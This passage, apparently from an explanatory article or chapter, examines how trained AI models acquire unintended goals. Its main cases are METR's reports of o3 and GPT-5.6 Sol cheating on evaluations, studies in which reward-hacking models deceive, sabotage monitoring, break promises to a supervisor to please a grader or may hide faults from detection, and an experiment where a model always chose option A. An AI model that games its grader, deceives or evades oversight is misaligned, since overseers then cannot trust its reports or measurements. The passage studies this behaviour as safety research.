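| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

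Each row covers 20 runs, so the differences between rows could easily be due to chance. But if o3 had cheated only because it misunderstood the task, a plain instruction should have reduced the cheating far more than it did. This is the information test from the section on the jewel beetle, and the result suggests that the cheating was not just a factual mistake.

The diagnosis does not apply to all of o3's cheating. On some tasks it reliably answered that its actions did fit the user's intention, so it may have misread the request. METR also suggests that a model may treat some tasks as games in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge. METR detected cheating in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where the model could see exactly how the scoring worked.

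METR's tests gave o3 no reward for a high score. The model had probably learned to seek high scores in training, where cheating was sometimes rewarded, and kept doing so in the tests. A flaw in a reward can thus give a model a lasting tendency, and fixing the reward afterwards does not remove that tendency unless the model is trained further.

According to Rogero, the AI company Anthropic found in November 2025 that a model which had learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed helped more. Why this works is still poorly understood. One suggestion is that a model which cheats with permission is still following instructions, so it does not learn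 to defy them.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*) trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse.

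Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to finish it. The researchers ran this test on an early and a late version of o3 from a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
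| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The method resembles a devaluation test, with the grader's approval in place of food. The late version mostly stopped being honest when honesty no longer seemed to please the grader. Both copies had learned that the leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so a wish to please the leaders cannot explain the result.

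Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models that they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think its training had not fully worked. That is plausible, but it leaves the method less well tested in the case that matters most.

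Models that other researchers had trained to reward hack were also more sensitive to beliefs about the grader. On one choice of programming style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in another. The o3 results come from unfinished versions, so they show what reinforcement learning can produce rather than how the released model behaves.

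### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

Asking a model what it values is a simple check but an unreliable one, because training a model to describe good values may be easier than training it to have them. METR notes that models claim they would never reward hack and then do so. An answer given after the event shows only that the model can recognise cheating when asked, not that the same judgement played any part in its choice.

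Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is better evidence because developers can read it alongside the action, but it is still incomplete. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that looked for signs of awareness of a grader in the internal activity of the model Claude Opus 4.8. The study found such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

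A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Its choice looked right, but anyone who saw only the choice would have misjudged the motive. This is one reason the researchers changed the model's beliefs by training instead of stating the grader's preference in the task.

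A model's admission that it cheated deserves more weight than a denial, because training a model to appear well-behaved makes a false admission unlikely. Even so, an admission may be an imitation of something in the training data.

### When cheating changes the measurement

Wrong goals also make it hard to measure what a system can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR (2026) gives three estimates of the model's time horizon.

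| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. Counting cheating as failure may make the estimate too low, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving those runs out removes most of the evidence about the longest tasks. METR wanted to know how the model would have done if it had tried to solve every task as intended, and none of the three methods measures that.

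METR is somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It adds that far fewer visible faults in a later model could be worrying, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Finding fewer faults can mean that a model's values have improved or that it has become better at hiding its faults. Developers therefore also need evidence that does not depend on seeing the model misbehave, such as a test that changes what it believes about the grader, or a record of whether they trained it to hide the signs they are looking for.

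### From human tastes to AI goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw a much broader conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food rather than a desire for descendants, and once they had the technology they made ice cream and sucralose. An observer who knew only what selection favoured could hardly have predicted either. Yudkowsky and Soares think training an AI system is similar, because it preserves whatever produces high-scoring behaviour rather than installing the goal the designers intended. They expect a very capable system to develop goals that nobody predicted and to achieve them in ways that harm people.

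Langosco and colleagues use a milder form of the comparison. They use human tastes to illustrate how a proxy can be easier to learn than the goal behind it, but they do not conclude that learned goals must be strange or disastrous.

Critics point out that designers choose the training data, whereas nobody chose the environments in which humans evolved. A designer who worries about a sweetener can put sweeteners in the training data. The coin experiments support this objection, since a little variety in the coin's position largely solved the problem. But the researchers knew which feature to vary. In a system that answers questions on every subject, far more features happen to go with the reward. And if the grader is always right, more data can't distinguish a model whose goal is the grader's approval from one whose goal is to help.

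Another objection is that training changes the system itself, whereas natural selection could change only genes, which build a brain that then learns for decades. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that training is therefore more like a person's learning than like evolution, and that evolution is closer to a designer's choice of reward and learning method. This is a real difference, since a failure that natural selection would take many generations to correct can change a network within one training step. However, training adjusts whatever produced the behaviour it scores, and it has no separate access to the goal. The coin agent learned to run right even though training adjusted its network directly throughout. Faster learning also doesn't correct a reward that leaves something out, as with the cola drinker.

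Designers can also test a system and retrain it before they release it, whereas natural selection could not test our ancestors' appetites on supermarket food and correct them in advance. This is the strongest of the objections, provided the tests include the situations that matter and retraining changes the system's goal. The maze agents of Brown and Young kept some of their first preferences after further training. Højmark and colleagues add that retraining a model that seeks the grader's approval may only teach it what the grader approves of in one more situation.

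Success in training does not reveal what a system is pursuing, and a proxy can fail when circumstances change. These parts of the analogy with evolution hold up, and the experiments support them without any appeal to evolution. The evidence is weaker for the claim that AI goals will be practically impossible to predict. Brown and Young could predict much of what their agents preferred from how they had trained them. Their agents are tiny compared with a language model, so this result weakens the claim without refuting it. Human tastes alone can't establish how far trained goals will drift, because they are a single case and evolution had no designer checking the results.

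### A worked check: the model that always chose A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, created a failure simple enough to diagnose step by step. They turned school-level maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained several language models to write out their reasoning and then choose an answer. In one version, the correct answer was always option A. In the other, the same options appeared in random order. The researchers tested all the models on 135 new problems with the options in random order.

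The standard is to choose the correct answer. These are the average results for one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| | Trained with answers in random order | Trained with the answer always A |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct answer | 67% | 26% |
| Chose A | 33% | 99% |
| Reached the right number but chose wrongly | 0.2% | 29% |
| Chose A on unrelated questions | 27% | 77% |

The model scored 26%, about what guessing would give, but forgotten maths or misread problems can't explain all of its errors. In 29% of cases, its reasoning reached the right number and it still chose the wrong option. In one example, the reasoning explicitly rejected A and the model then selected it.

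The model chose correctly in 26% of cases. In another 29% it reached the right number but chose wrongly, and in the remaining 45% the check found no sign of correct reasoning. For the model trained with random order, that last figure was about 33%. The exact split is uncertain, because when Mishra and colleagues had another language model judge the reasoning instead, it put the proportion of right reasoning with a wrong choice at 43%. The training may have made the model a little worse at maths, but it mainly stopped the model from basing its choice on the maths.

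The reward was right on every training question, because A was always the correct answer, and it gives the model a low score on the new questions. According to the earlier table, both facts are evidence against a badly specified reward and for a learned goal that differs from the intended one. The designers' mistake was to use only training examples in which "choose A" and "choose the correct answer" led to the same answer.

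To check that the model was following the option's position and not its content, the researchers used a question with one harmful and one honest option. The model chose the harmful option in 84% of 50 attempts when it was at A, and never when it was at B. Someone who saw only the first version might have concluded that the model had acquired harmful values. Moving the text ruled out that explanation here, though this was a single question.

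The test does not show exactly what the model learned. It may have learned to choose the first option or the one labelled A, and listing the options from D to A would show which. The test also does not show whether choosing A is a goal or only a habit, like that of a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food when it is full. Only a goal should lead the model to take extra steps to reach A if someone put an obstacle in the way.

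The obvious remedy is more training with the answers in random order, and the researchers gave the models 200 further steps of it. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-3B almost never reasoned correctly and then chose the wrong answer, but the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B still did so in 18% of cases. In Llama 3.2-3B, the average rate of this error on maths problems fell to under 1%, but two of the retrained copies still chose A on 76% and 72% of questions about subjects such as biology and management. Developers who tested these copies only on maths would have missed this.
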